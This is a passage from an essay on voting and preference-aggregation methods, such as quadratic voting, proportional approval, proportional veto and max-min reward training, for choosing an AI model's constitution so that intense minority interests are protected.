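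Other prices don't have this effect. If the price were the cube of the number of votes, the number of votes each person bought would rise only with the square root of their stake. The twenty would cast about 49 votes for every 80 from the majority, and the harmful rule would pass. If every vote cost the same, anyone who found one vote worth buying would want as many as possible, and whoever cared most or had the most money would decide.

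Lalley and Weyl point out that this argument's assumption is false in their model, because voters don't all have the same chance of changing the result. They prove that the scheme still approaches the utilitarian outcome as the number of voters grows. Their proof measures gains and losses in money, so the scheme has the same difficulty with wealth as stated willingness to pay.

### A fixed budget

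An organiser can remove the influence of wealth by giving everyone the same number of credits to spend across many questions. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (Georgescu, Fox and colleagues, 2024) analyses this version and describes it as the most practical. The square rule still applies, so a person with 25 credits can cast five votes on one question or one vote on each of 25 questions.

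Suppose 100 people vote on 25 principles for an AI assistant. Twenty of them put all their credits on one principle, which gives it 5 votes each, or 100 in total. The other eighty oppose it but care about all 25 principles equally, so they cast one vote on each. The twenty win by 100 to 80 but have no say on the other 24 principles.

The result changes if the twenty need more than one thing. The table allows fractions of a vote.

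| How the twenty spend their credits | Their votes on each principle they contest | Votes of the eighty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on one principle | 100 | 80 | They win it |
| Evenly on two | 71 | 80 | They lose both |
| Evenly on all 25 | 20 | 80 | They lose all 25 |

If each of the twenty loses 6 units of utility in each of 25 defeats, and each of the eighty gains 1 unit each time, total utility falls by 1,000. But twenty people who care about only one question, and would lose only 1 unit each on it, could block a rule that would have raised total utility by 60.

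This happens because a fixed budget measures priority within a person's own list. If two questions are worth 3 and 4 units to someone, they do best to cast 3 votes on the first and 4 on the second, which uses up 25 credits. Someone to whom the questions are worth 30 and 40 units has the same budget and casts the same votes. In effect, each person's list of preferences is scaled to a standard length. Feffer and colleagues made the same adjustment in their model of the self-driving car, so the budget loses the same information. An organiser may still prefer it, because Goodin and Tanasoca's argument for giving everyone equal total power applies directly. RadicalxChange's *Quadratic Voting* defends the scheme in similar terms, saying that everyone has a fixed amount of "voice" and that shouting about one issue leaves less for the rest.

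A very small minority gains little even on its most important question. Five blind users who put all their credits on one principle can outvote 95 opponents only if the opponents spread theirs evenly over more than 361 questions. Collective Constitutional AI had 275 statements. Giving everyone more credits wouldn't help, because both sides' votes would grow in the same proportion. If credits bought votes one for one, the five would win if their opponents spread their credits evenly over more than 19 questions. But people would then do best to put everything on a single question, and their votes would no longer show how much more it mattered to them than the next.

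A majority that expects a concentrated vote can also defeat it with few extra credits. In the vote that the twenty won by 100 to 80, the eighty would have won if 21 of them had each cast a second vote. Each of the 21 would have spent 4 credits instead of 1 and given up voting on three other questions.

Groups can get more votes for their credits by splitting the votes among members. Two people with 25 credits each, who want to cast 5 votes each on different questions, can agree to cast 3 votes each on both. Each question then gets 6 votes instead of 5, and each person has 7 credits left. Someone with a second account can double their votes. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents and blockchains, warns that fake accounts become a more serious threat when AI agents can create them cheaply. A project that checks who its thousand participants are is less vulnerable to this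 than an open online vote.

The same survey reports that when voters share a goal but some know more than others about how to reach it, quadratic voting can do worse than a scheme in which every vote costs the same. This is because the rising price of votes can discourage the best-informed people from voting. Many questions about an AI's behaviour are partly about how to reach a shared goal, such as whether it should tell everyone with chest pain to call an ambulance.

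### Do people use the extra votes as intended?

Storable votes are a simpler kind of budget. Each person gets a stock of votes for a series of proposals and can cast several on one proposal, with each vote using up only one from the stock. The single bonus vote that Casella and Gelman proposed for referendums is a small version of this. In *An Experimental Study of Storable Votes*, Casella, Gelman and Palfrey tested the idea in the laboratory. Participants didn't find the best strategy, which is hard to calculate, but they cast more votes when more was at stake for them. The group's total payoff was very close to what the best strategy would have produced.

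Casella and Gelman also studied when extra votes help a large electorate. If supporters and opponents have the same distribution of intensities, the gain per person approaches zero as the population grows, because the two sides' average intensities become nearly equal. A lasting gain requires one side to care more. They prove that a bonus vote raises expected utility if voters divide evenly on every proposal and strong feelings are consistently more common on one side. This is encouraging for close votes, but it doesn't cover a minority of 20% or 5%. They also note that saying one side cares more requires a standard of comparison. Voting on several proposals at once supplies one, because each proposal can be measured against the others, though this again compares proposals within each person's list.

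Casella and Sanchez (2020), in *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, tried both kinds of budget on four initiatives prepared for California's 2016 ballot. They surveyed two samples of Californians and used the answers to simulate many elections. Both systems let a minority win some of the time, and by the researchers' measure both raised total welfare and reduced inequality compared with majority voting. An earlier version, *Storable Votes and Quadratic Voting*, reports that quadratic voting produced more minority victories and higher average welfare, but also more cases in which a minority won when it shouldn't have. People can read four proposals and decide which matters most, but ranking 275 statements about AI would be much harder.

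A budget may not be necessary just to find out who cares. In *Who cares?*, Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024) randomly gave Americans one of three questionnaires. In the first, people rated only how far they agreed with each statement. In the second, they also rated how important the issue was to them personally, and in the third they received a quadratic budget of votes. The researchers found that the importance question and the budget were both better than plain agreement at identifying people who cared enough to act on their opinions. Adding an importance question to a survey like Collective Constitutional AI would be an easy improvement. The answers would still be better evidence of how strongly people feel than of how much they have at stake, since a person who has given up on software may neither act nor call the issue important.

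### A trial on an AI model

In *Aligning AI with Public Values*, Sharma, Potter and colleagues (2024) used quadratic voting for a decision about AI. They recruited 114 American users of generative AI and showed them GPT-4's description of a clip from a 2020 presidential debate. Participants discussed the description with a chatbot and then with each other. They then divided tokens among four options for improving how such models interpret political videos.

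The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four groups. In two groups, the number of votes a person cast for an option equaled the square root of the number of tokens they spent on it. In the other two, which used weighted voting, each token counted as one vote. Within each pair, one group gave everyone the same number of tokens and the other gave 80% of the tokens to 20% of the people. For each group, the table shows the average share of tokens people put on each option and their average rating of the voting process from 1 to 5. The shares don't all add up to 100%.

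| Method and division of tokens | Keep current model | More specific facts | User feedback loop | Speakers' emotions | Rating of process |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic, equal | 8% | 43% | 15% | 26% | 3.89 |
| Quadratic, 20/80 | 12% | 33% | 22% | 31% | 4.17 |
| Weighted, equal | 12% | 39% | 19% | 29% | 3.96 |
| Weighted, 20/80 | 14% | 40% | 19% | 24% | 3.93 |

The option of more specific facts received the largest share in every group, so the method did not change which option people liked best. Sharma and colleagues emphasise what participants thought of the process. In a statistical analysis of the ratings, people were less worried about unexpected outcomes under quadratic voting (by 0.48 points) and under equal tokens (by 0.40). But the group that combined quadratic voting with unequal tokens gave the highest overall rating. Each group had fewer than 31 people and there were many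 questions about the process, so some differences would appear by chance.

The square root softens inequality. Under the 20/80 split, a favoured person has 16 times as many tokens as anyone else but can cast only four times as many votes on a single option. One participant liked "the square thing" for this reason. However, the favoured people stood in for early adopters and had no greater stake in the decision, and no one faced a serious loss under any of the four options. The trial therefore shows that ordinary users can operate a vote budget and are fairly satisfied with it, but it does not show that a budget protects an intense minority.

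### Why exaggeration is hard to prevent

Suppose the people in the 80/20 example rate the rule honestly, the 80 at +1 and the 20 at −6. The mean is −0.4 and the rule fails. One of the 80 could then reason that a rating of +10 would help her side more. If all 100 people exaggerate to the ends of the scale, the mean is +6 and the rule passes, as it would in a majority vote. If only the majority exaggerates, the mean is even higher. Participants in a one-off research survey have little reason to exaggerate, because they can't tell what their answers will change. They would have more reason if the organiser announced that ratings would decide how a widely used model behaves, especially if campaign groups told their members how to answer.

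Schmitz and Tröger (2010), in *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule*, consider a single choice between two options, made without payments. They prove that a rule can't respond to how strongly people care if it treats everyone alike and makes honesty each person's best policy whatever others do. If reporting an intensity of 6 gave someone a better chance of getting their way than reporting 1, everyone on that side would report 6. Both reports must therefore give the same chance, so the rule can use only the number of people on each side.

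A weaker standard requires only that honesty be best when everyone else is honest. Reported intensity can then affect the result, but if people's preferences are independent of one another, it can't change anyone's overall chance of getting their way. Schmitz and Tröger give an example with two people, each equally likely to gain or lose 1 or 2 from a proposal. The proposal passes if both gain. If one gains exactly what the other loses, a coin decides, and otherwise it fails. Reporting 2 instead of 1 changes which opponent a supporter can tie with, but not how likely a tie is, so lying brings no advantage. When people are alike in advance and either option is equally likely to suit them, simple majority gives at least as much expected utility as any rule that meets this standard, including the one in the example.

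They find an exception when minorities tend to be more strongly affected than majorities. It may then be better to toss a coin unless the majority is large enough. Suppose each person on the smaller side always cares six times as much as each person on the larger side. With 80 people against 20, following the majority leaves total utility 40 lower than siding with the minority would, while a coin toss leaves it 20 lower on average. The rule can't always favor the smaller side, because people would then gain by voting against what they want.

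Azrieli and colleagues obtained their more hopeful result in 2025 by dropping the assumption that people are alike in advance. In their example with three people, a rule that uses reported intensities yields nearly twice the expected total utility of the best rule that only counts votes. The third person, who has little at stake, has no reason to exaggerate, because the proposal has a one in four chance of passing whatever she reports. To keep that chance fixed, the rule needs some strange provisions, such as passing the proposal if all three people report a loss of 100. Without this provision, the third person could block the proposal by claiming to have a lot at stake.

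Azrieli and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is sensitive to what the designer and all the participants know in advance about each person's likely gains and losses. A designer who knew the stakes of each kind of participant that precisely would have little need to ask about them. The advantage over counting votes disappears if honesty has to be each participant's best strategy whatever others do. Azrieli and colleagues also cite a proof by Ehlers and colleagues that it disappears if small changes in reports must cause only small changes in the outcome.

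Charging real money for votes makes exaggeration expensive, but it favours the rich. Another way to limit exaggeration is to link many decisions. As Casella and Gelman explain, Jackson and Sonnenschein showed in 2007 that limiting how people assign priorities across many decisions can bring the results as close as one likes to the utilitarian ideal. For example, if participants can be expected to care strongly about one principle in ten, the organiser could let each person mark 30 out of 300 as vital, so that nobody could exaggerate about everything. But the proof applies to decisions that are alike and independent, and the limit has to match how often each person cares strongly. Someone who would be badly hurt by 60 of the principles could mark only 30 of them, the same number as someone with hardly anything at stake.

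## Can protections for minority groups stand in for intensity?

Asking people how strongly they care gives them a reason to exaggerate. Some voting rules avoid the question by giving each group a share of the outcome, or a power to block, that depends on the group's size. If minorities with intense preferences did well enough under such rules, nobody would need to measure how much they care.

### Electing a constitution

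Bachmann and colleagues suggest treating the choice of a constitution as a committee election, in which the candidates are principles and the winners together form the constitution. They note that Collective Constitutional AI offered no formal guarantees and did not use existing knowledge from voting theory about such elections. One guarantee they discuss is proportionality, under which a group making up 30% of the people should be able to influence at least 30% of the decisions.

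The Danish mathematician Thorvald Thiele devised a rule of this kind in 1895, when Sweden was about to introduce universal suffrage and its conservatives expected to become a minority. Voting theorists now call it proportional approval voting. As Peters and Skowron (2019) explain in *Proportionality and the Limits of Welfarism*, each voter approves any number of candidates, and a committee earns points from each voter according to m, the number of its members that the voter approves:

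points from one voter = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m

The committee with the most points wins. Each additional principle a group gets into the constitution earns it fewer points, so a group that already has several finds it harder to add another.

In one example, 100 voters choose ten principles for a constitution. Seventy approve the same ten principles, and the other thirty approve ten different ones. Counting approvals gives every majority principle 70 and every minority principle 30, so the majority's list fills all ten places. Under proportional approval voting, the majority's first principle adds 70 points, its second 35, and its seventh 10. The minority's first adds 30, its second 15, and its third 10. An eighth majority principle would add only 8.75 and a fourth minority principle 7.5, so the constitution has seven principles from the majority's list and three from the minority's.

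Now suppose each person in the majority gains 1 unit of utility from every principle they approve, and nobody loses utility from principles they don't approve. The table shows total utility.

| Constitution | Minority members gain 1 per principle | Minority members gain 10 per principle |
|---|---|---|
| Ten from the majority's list | 700 | 700 |
| Seven and three | 580 | 1,390 |
| Ten from the minority's list | 300 | 3,000 |

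The ballots are the same in both columns, so the rule chooses seven majority principles and three minority ones both times. If everyone has equal stakes, the whole group loses 120 units compared with counting approvals. If the minority has ten times as much at stake, the whole group gains 690, but giving the minority every place would have gained 2,300. Seven and three is better than ten and none whenever a minority member gains more than 7/3 as much from a principle as a majority member does. The rule therefore limits the damage when an organiser doesn't know who cares more, but it doesn't measure who does.

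Bachmann and colleagues allow that people may deserve more weight if a system affects them more. They also write that a fair method for a long series of decisions would ideally take intensity into account, but they leave open how it would do so.

### Which groups have a claim

Theorists have tried to define when a group deserves a place in the constitution. The basic condition, justified representation, says that with n voters and k places, if at least n/k people all approve some principle, at least one of them must approve something in the constitution. A stronger version extends this to larger groups. For example, if three times as many people all approve the same three principles, at least one of them must approve three principles in the constitution. Proportional approval voting meets both conditions. *An Axiomatic Analysis of Proportionality Notions in Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting*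 (2026) calls the idea behind them cohesiveness, since a group's claim depends on its size and on how many principles all its members approve.

With 1,002 participants and 75 principles, as in Collective Constitutional AI, 14 people who support the same principle would be enough for a claim, even if they had nothing else in common. Blind participants who disagree about politics and humour could have a claim based on one principle about screen readers. But 14 people with different rare illnesses, who each need a different rule, would have no claim.

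The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds. Under the basic condition, the group counts as represented as soon as one of the 14 approves at least one principle in the constitution, such as one about honesty. This is true even though honesty would have been included without them and the screen-reader principle matters far more to them.

### Spending a share on what matters most

A minority can partly solve this problem by approving fewer principles. The Swedish mathematician Edvard Phragmén, Thiele's rival, published an example in 1899. In a scaled-down version, 100 voters choose five principles. All of them approve one principle. Seventy-five also approve four others, and the other 25 also approve a different four.

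| Ballots | Points for the consensus principle, three majority principles and one minority principle | Points for the consensus principle and four majority principles |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone approves the consensus principle | 193.75 | 196.25 |
| The minority approves only its own four | 181.25 | 171.25 |

If the 25 answer honestly, they get nothing of their own, because the rule counts the consensus principle as their share. If they leave it off their ballots, they win a place. The consensus principle then has only the majority's 75 supporters, so it ties with the majority's four principles for the other four places. One minority vote for it would break the tie. A group with one urgent need can approve nothing else, which directs its whole share to that need. Its ballots then contain some information about intensity, but only about how its members rank their own concerns.

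This takes more knowledge than most participants have. The 25 must judge how many of them can leave the consensus principle off their ballots without making it fail. They must also settle on the same wording, because fourteen people who each approve a different statement about accessibility have no joint claim. Merging duplicates, as Huang and colleagues did, would help with this. Finally, they have to see the statement, and only about two of any 14 participants in Collective Constitutional AI would have voted on a given statement.

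Phragmén thought it a serious flaw that Thiele's rule penalized a small party for supporting a candidate whom everyone liked. Peters and Skowron propose Rule X, which avoids this flaw. Each voter starts with a budget of 1, and each principle costs n/k, which is 20 in this example. Supporters share the cost as evenly as they can, and at each step the rule buys the principle that costs its supporters least per person. Everyone pays 0.20 for the consensus principle. The majority voters then have 0.80 each, enough for three more principles, and the minority voters have enough for one, so the 25 get their place without hiding their support for the consensus principle. As with a vote budget, however, everyone's budget is equal, so someone with ten times as much at stake in everything can't buy any more.

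Equal budgets also favour people who want the same things. Peters and Skowron give an example with six voters and twelve places. Three voters approve three candidates in common and one more each, while the other three each approve three candidates whom nobody else approves. Phragmén's rule, which also gives voters equal power, gives each of the first three voters four candidates they approve and each of the others two. Thiele's rule gives every voter three. These numbers add up to 18 under both rules, but the voters whose preferences nobody shares do better under Thiele's.

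### The right to block

All these rules assume that people can ignore the principles they didn't ask for. Aziz, Guo and Lederer (2026), in *Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences*, compare a buffet, where guests can leave the dishes they dislike, with a binding code for supervising PhD students. Everyone has to follow the whole code, so it may matter more that no group strongly objects to too much of it. They add that if people are polarised, a rule that gives each group its favourites may put contradictory points into a joint statement. An AI model's constitution is more like the code than the buffet.

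In 1981, the economist Hervé Moulin defined the proportional veto core, which lets groups of voters block options in proportion to their size. A group can block an option if the share of options that all its members prefer to it is greater than 1 minus the group's share of the voters. Roughly, 20% of voters can rule out the fifth of the options that they like least. Moulin proved that at least one option always survives.

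*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) adapts this to collective consent, the question of which options a society should permit. Voters say which options they find acceptable and also rank them, and any number of options may pass. Voters cannot help block an option they accept. With only that change, a minority's blocking power is proportional to its size, but an option can pass with hardly any support. In tests on a survey about who should receive donated kidneys, the least popular option to pass typically had only 8% approval.

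Doubling everyone's blocking power ensures that at least half the voters accept whatever passes, but it also doubles the power of tiny groups. Dong and colleagues prefer a rule that divides the number of blockers by the number of people who accept the option, instead of by the number of voters.

| Blockers' share of voters | Share of the list they can block: proportional veto | Approval-weighted veto | Doubled veto |
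|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 5.3% | 10% |
| 20% | 20% | 25% | 40% |
| 40% | 40% | 67% | 80% |
| Support an option needs to pass | No minimum | Half | Half |

The middle figures assume that everyone outside the group accepts the option. Small groups get little more than their proportional share, but a group's power grows quickly as it approaches half the voters.

A veto of this kind can roughly substitute for intensity, because people will use it on whatever harms them most. Imagine ten proposals that each give 80 people 1 unit of utility. Eight take 1 unit from each of the other 20 people, and two take 20 units from each. If all ten pass, total utility falls by 160. Under the approval-weighted veto, the 20 can block the two worst, and total utility rises by 480. But if they would lose only about 1 unit each from every proposal, and still agree on which two are slightly worse, they can block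 those two as well. Total utility then rises by about 480 instead of 600. The veto raises total utility when a minority's losses are concentrated in a few proposals, but it works the same way whether the group's worst loss is trivial or ruinous.

The proportional veto protects scattered minorities better than group-aware consensus, which protects only objectors who vote alike on many questions. Under the veto, five people in 100 could block one of 275 statements even if they agreed about little else, provided that between them they ranked no more than 12 other statements as low or lower. They would need to rank or rate the whole list. The result also depends on how the list is written. If five of ten options are versions of the same joke about religion, 20% of voters can block at most one version.

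Dong and colleagues tested the rules on several datasets, including 319 requests from OpenAI's CoVal survey. For 50 of those requests, the rule that permits whatever half the voters accept let through at least one response that the proportional veto would have blocked. By definition, the approval-weighted veto never does this. CoVal has only four responses per request, so under the approval-weighted veto a group needs more than a fifth of the voters to block a response that everyone else accepts, and more than an eighth to block one that only half the voters accept. The data therefore provide little evidence about how the rules treat a minority of 5%.

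Their most useful comparison is with a rule that does count intensity. It permits an option when its average utility is higher than voters' average threshold for acceptability. In 12 of the CoVal cases and 27 of the 60 kidney cases, this rule permitted an option that the proportional veto would have blocked. Evidently, a method can do well at counting intensity and badly at protecting minorities, or the reverse.

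### When a minority wants something included

A veto does little for people who need a protection added, because majorities can also block rules and have more power to do so. Suppose 20 people need a rule about screen readers and 80 mildly oppose it. The approval-weighted veto excludes the rule because fewer than half the voters accept it.

These protections work better when the options are rival answers to one question and one of them must be chosen. If a minority can rule out the answers it finds unacceptable, those that remain will tend to be ones it can tolerate. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) uses the veto core to look for such answers when an AI model can write a practically unlimited number of them. Its algorithm samples statements and voters, and with high probability it finds a statement that is at least approximately in the core.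 A minority could then benefit from a compromise that nobody had proposed, such as allowing tables but requiring a plain-text version.

Aziz and colleagues extend the veto to a whole committee. The organiser reverses everyone's ranking and uses a proportional rule to elect the principles to leave out. In the example with 70 and 30 voters and ten places for twenty principles, this again produces seven of the majority's principles and three of the minority's. With fifteen places, a standard guarantee of proportional inclusion allows all ten of the majority's principles and five of the minority's. Under the veto version, the 30 are entitled to at least one of the five exclusions, so at least one of the majority's principles has to go. That is valuable if one of the ten would hurt them badly. But checking whether a constitution respects every group's veto is computationally hard in general, so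 outsiders may find it difficult to audit a long one.

### Training for the worst-off group

Developers can also protect minorities when they train a model on people's choices. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) begin by proving that a single reward model must serve some groups badly. The minimum damage is greater for smaller groups and for groups with more unusual tastes, but it doesn't depend on how much a group cares.

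Their remedy has two stages. In the first, the developer decides how many groups there are and starts with one reward model for each. An algorithm assigns every person to the model that best predicts their choices, refits each model to the people assigned to it, and repeats until the groups stop changing. In the second, the developer trains the assistant. At each step, the developer finds the group whose reward model gives the current assistant the lowest average score, and adjusts the assistant to raise that score. The aim is to make the lowest score as high as possible.

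In a small experiment with film reviews, 80% of the simulated people wanted positive reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary training produced positive but wordy reviews, while max-min training produced positive, short ones. This was an easy case because the two wishes don't conflict. In a larger experiment, GPT-4 simulated people from groups with different tastes. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, a single reward model correctly predicted 42% of the minority's choices, compared with 70% when the groups were the same size. On one pair of groups, the max-min model's answers beat the original model's 60% of the time by the minority's standards and 57.5% by the majority's. With ordinary training on the ten-to-one data, the figures were 45% and 55%, respectively.

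These results are encouraging, but GPT-4 was also the judge, and the test used only 50 requests. Chakraborty and colleagues also describe learning their separate reward models from groups of equal size. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) reports that max-min training becomes much less fair when one group supplies far less data than another, as minorities usually do. Its own method does better by first learning traits that the groups share, then estimating how they differ.

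A larger problem for total utility is that max-min training ignores both the size of a group and the size of its loss. If everyone starts at 10 units and a rule gives 80 people 1 more while 20 people lose 6, the lowest level drops to 4, so max-min rejects the rule, as a utilitarian would. But it also rejects the rule if the 20 lose only 1 each, or if a single person loses 1 and the other 99 gain. In *Egalitarian Judgment Aggregation*, Botan, de Haan and colleagues (2021) illustrate this with two people who disagree. A rule that puts the worst-off first favors a compromise between them, which stays the same however many people join one side. They also prove that under any such rule, someone can sometimes do better by being dishonest, so exaggeration remains a problem.

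Max-min can also fail an intense minority. If the 20 start at 20 units instead of 10, they still have 14 after losing 6, while the majority rises from 10 to 11. The rule therefore passes under max-min, even though total utility falls by 40. Max-min depends on how well off people are, and someone who is well off overall can still lose a great deal from one decision.

In practice, the method may not even identify the worst-off group. As with Eli's utilities, adding 5 to every reward in one group's model doesn't change any of the model's predictions, but it can change which group has the lowest score.

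The result also depends on how the groups are drawn. If everyone again starts at 10 and each of the 20 loses 3, max-min rejects the rule when the 20 form their own group. If the algorithm instead finds two groups of 50, each with 10 losers and 40 winners, the average gain in both groups is 0.2 units and max-min adopts the rule. Those averages use true utilities. Reward models fitted to choices would favour the rule in both groups even if each loser stood to lose 600.

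Brodkey and colleagues avoid much of this by letting the model answer different groups differently. They compare each group's result with the best that any single mix of responses could do for that group, so protecting one group need not make another worse off. If half the users want only response A and the other half only B, any single mix satisfies people half the time on average, while a model with information about who wants which can satisfy everyone. The groups can overlap, and adding more groups requires little extra data. But protecting a group that makes up 1% of users takes about ten times as many comparisons in total as protecting one that makes up 10%. The developer must also name the groups beforehand and know who belongs to them, and the method can't help when the harm comes from other people's use of the model.

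### Several statements instead of one

Another way to protect minorities is to choose several answers instead of one. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that summarises a population's views in a short list of statements, each representing an equal share of the people. A language model predicts how a person would rate a statement and writes new statements for a given set of people. To choose five statements for 100 people, the method looks for the statement that a group of 20 people would all rate as highly as possible. It adds that statement to the list, sets those 20 people aside, and repeats with the rest.

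If the language model did both jobs perfectly, the list would satisfy what Fish and colleagues call balanced justified representation. Each statement is matched with 20 people, and no other group of 20 or more could then name a different statement that all of them would rate at or above some level while each rates the statement they were matched with below that level.

They tested it on abortion policy. A hundred American adults wrote about their views, and the process produced five statements. Three clearly supported abortion rights, one opposed abortion, and one expressed discomfort with abortion but supported legal abortion in cases of special hardship. A second sample of 100 people then rated the statements. Each person was matched with one statement, and 84 said it captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", while only one rated it below "well". The average rating was 5.31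 on a scale from 0 to 6.

Part of that success comes from how the researchers matched people to statements, which was designed to maximise the average rating. Under the same procedure, five statements that GPT-4o wrote in a single step after reading everyone's answers averaged 5.15, and 78 people gave their matched statement one of the top two ratings. The process did better than GPT-4o's list on the guarantee itself. At most five people could object to the process's list in favour of a single statement from GPT-4o's, while up to nine could object to GPT-4o's list in favour of one from the process's, both well short of 20.

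The process uses only the order of the ratings, so it doesn't account for intensity. It would choose the same statements if the top rating counted as 600 instead of 6. A group also needs to make up a fifth of the population to be sure of a place in a list of five statements. The finished list describes disagreement, so a developer can't simply adopt it as a constitution. It could serve a model that presents a range of views, but a model that must either help with a request or refuse still needs another rule to decide.

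Halpern, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Proportionality in Ranking Compression*, do something similar for reward models. Nobody can train a separate one for each of a million people, so they ask how to replace many people's rankings with a few that represent them fairly. They consider three standards, which are easiest to see when 100 rankings become ten:

- If 30 people put a response in their top three, at least three of the ten rankings must do so.
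- If 30 people have the same two responses in their top two places, in either order, so must at least three of the ten.
- If 30 people prefer one response to another, at least three of the ten must agree.

Halpern and colleagues prove that each of the standards about top places can always be met on its own, and quickly. The standard about pairs can't always be met once there are at least two more people than output rankings. This is a drawback because developers usually collect choices between pairs. The failure may be rare, since the simplest counterexample they give, with four people and two output rankings, needs 24 responses, and a computer search found none with seven or fewer. The standard can also always be met when people's preferences line up along a single scale, such as from formal to casual.

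Fair compression keeps a minority's view in the system but doesn't determine how much influence it will have. In one proposed use, the reward models form a jury and vote on each answer. If three of the ten models represent the minority and the majority decides, the minority loses every dispute that splits the jury seven to three, as it would have in a vote of all 100 people.

### How the rules compare

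| Rule | Scattered minority | Wants something included | Wants something blocked | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional approval voting | Protected if its members approve the same principle | Yes, if the group is large enough for a place | No | Higher than under approval counting if the minority has enough more at stake |
| Approval-weighted veto | Protected if its members agree on what is worst | No, without majority support | Yes, for its least-liked options | Higher if its losses are concentrated in a few options |
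| Max-min training | Protected only if it forms its own group | Yes, while it is worst off | Yes, while it is worst off | Can fall a long way to spare one group a small loss |
| Generative Social Choice | Protected if one statement suits enough of its members | Yes, as one view among several | No | Depends on how a developer uses the list |
| Ranking compression | Protected if its members' rankings agree | Yes, within some of the rankings | No | Depends on how the rankings are later combined |

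For a constitution that applies to every user, the best combination is probably a proportional rule for choosing principles and a veto over the results. A group with one urgent need could use its share of the places to include a protection, and its veto to remove the principle that would hurt it most. Someone would have to decide whether the protection stays if the majority uses its own, larger veto against it. Five blind users in 100 would still be too few to be sure of one of ten places, however dangerous a misread dose of medicine might be. To include their principle, the organiser would have to make the constitution longer, persuade other people to approve the principle, or decide, based on evidence, that the stakes for blind users justify an exception.
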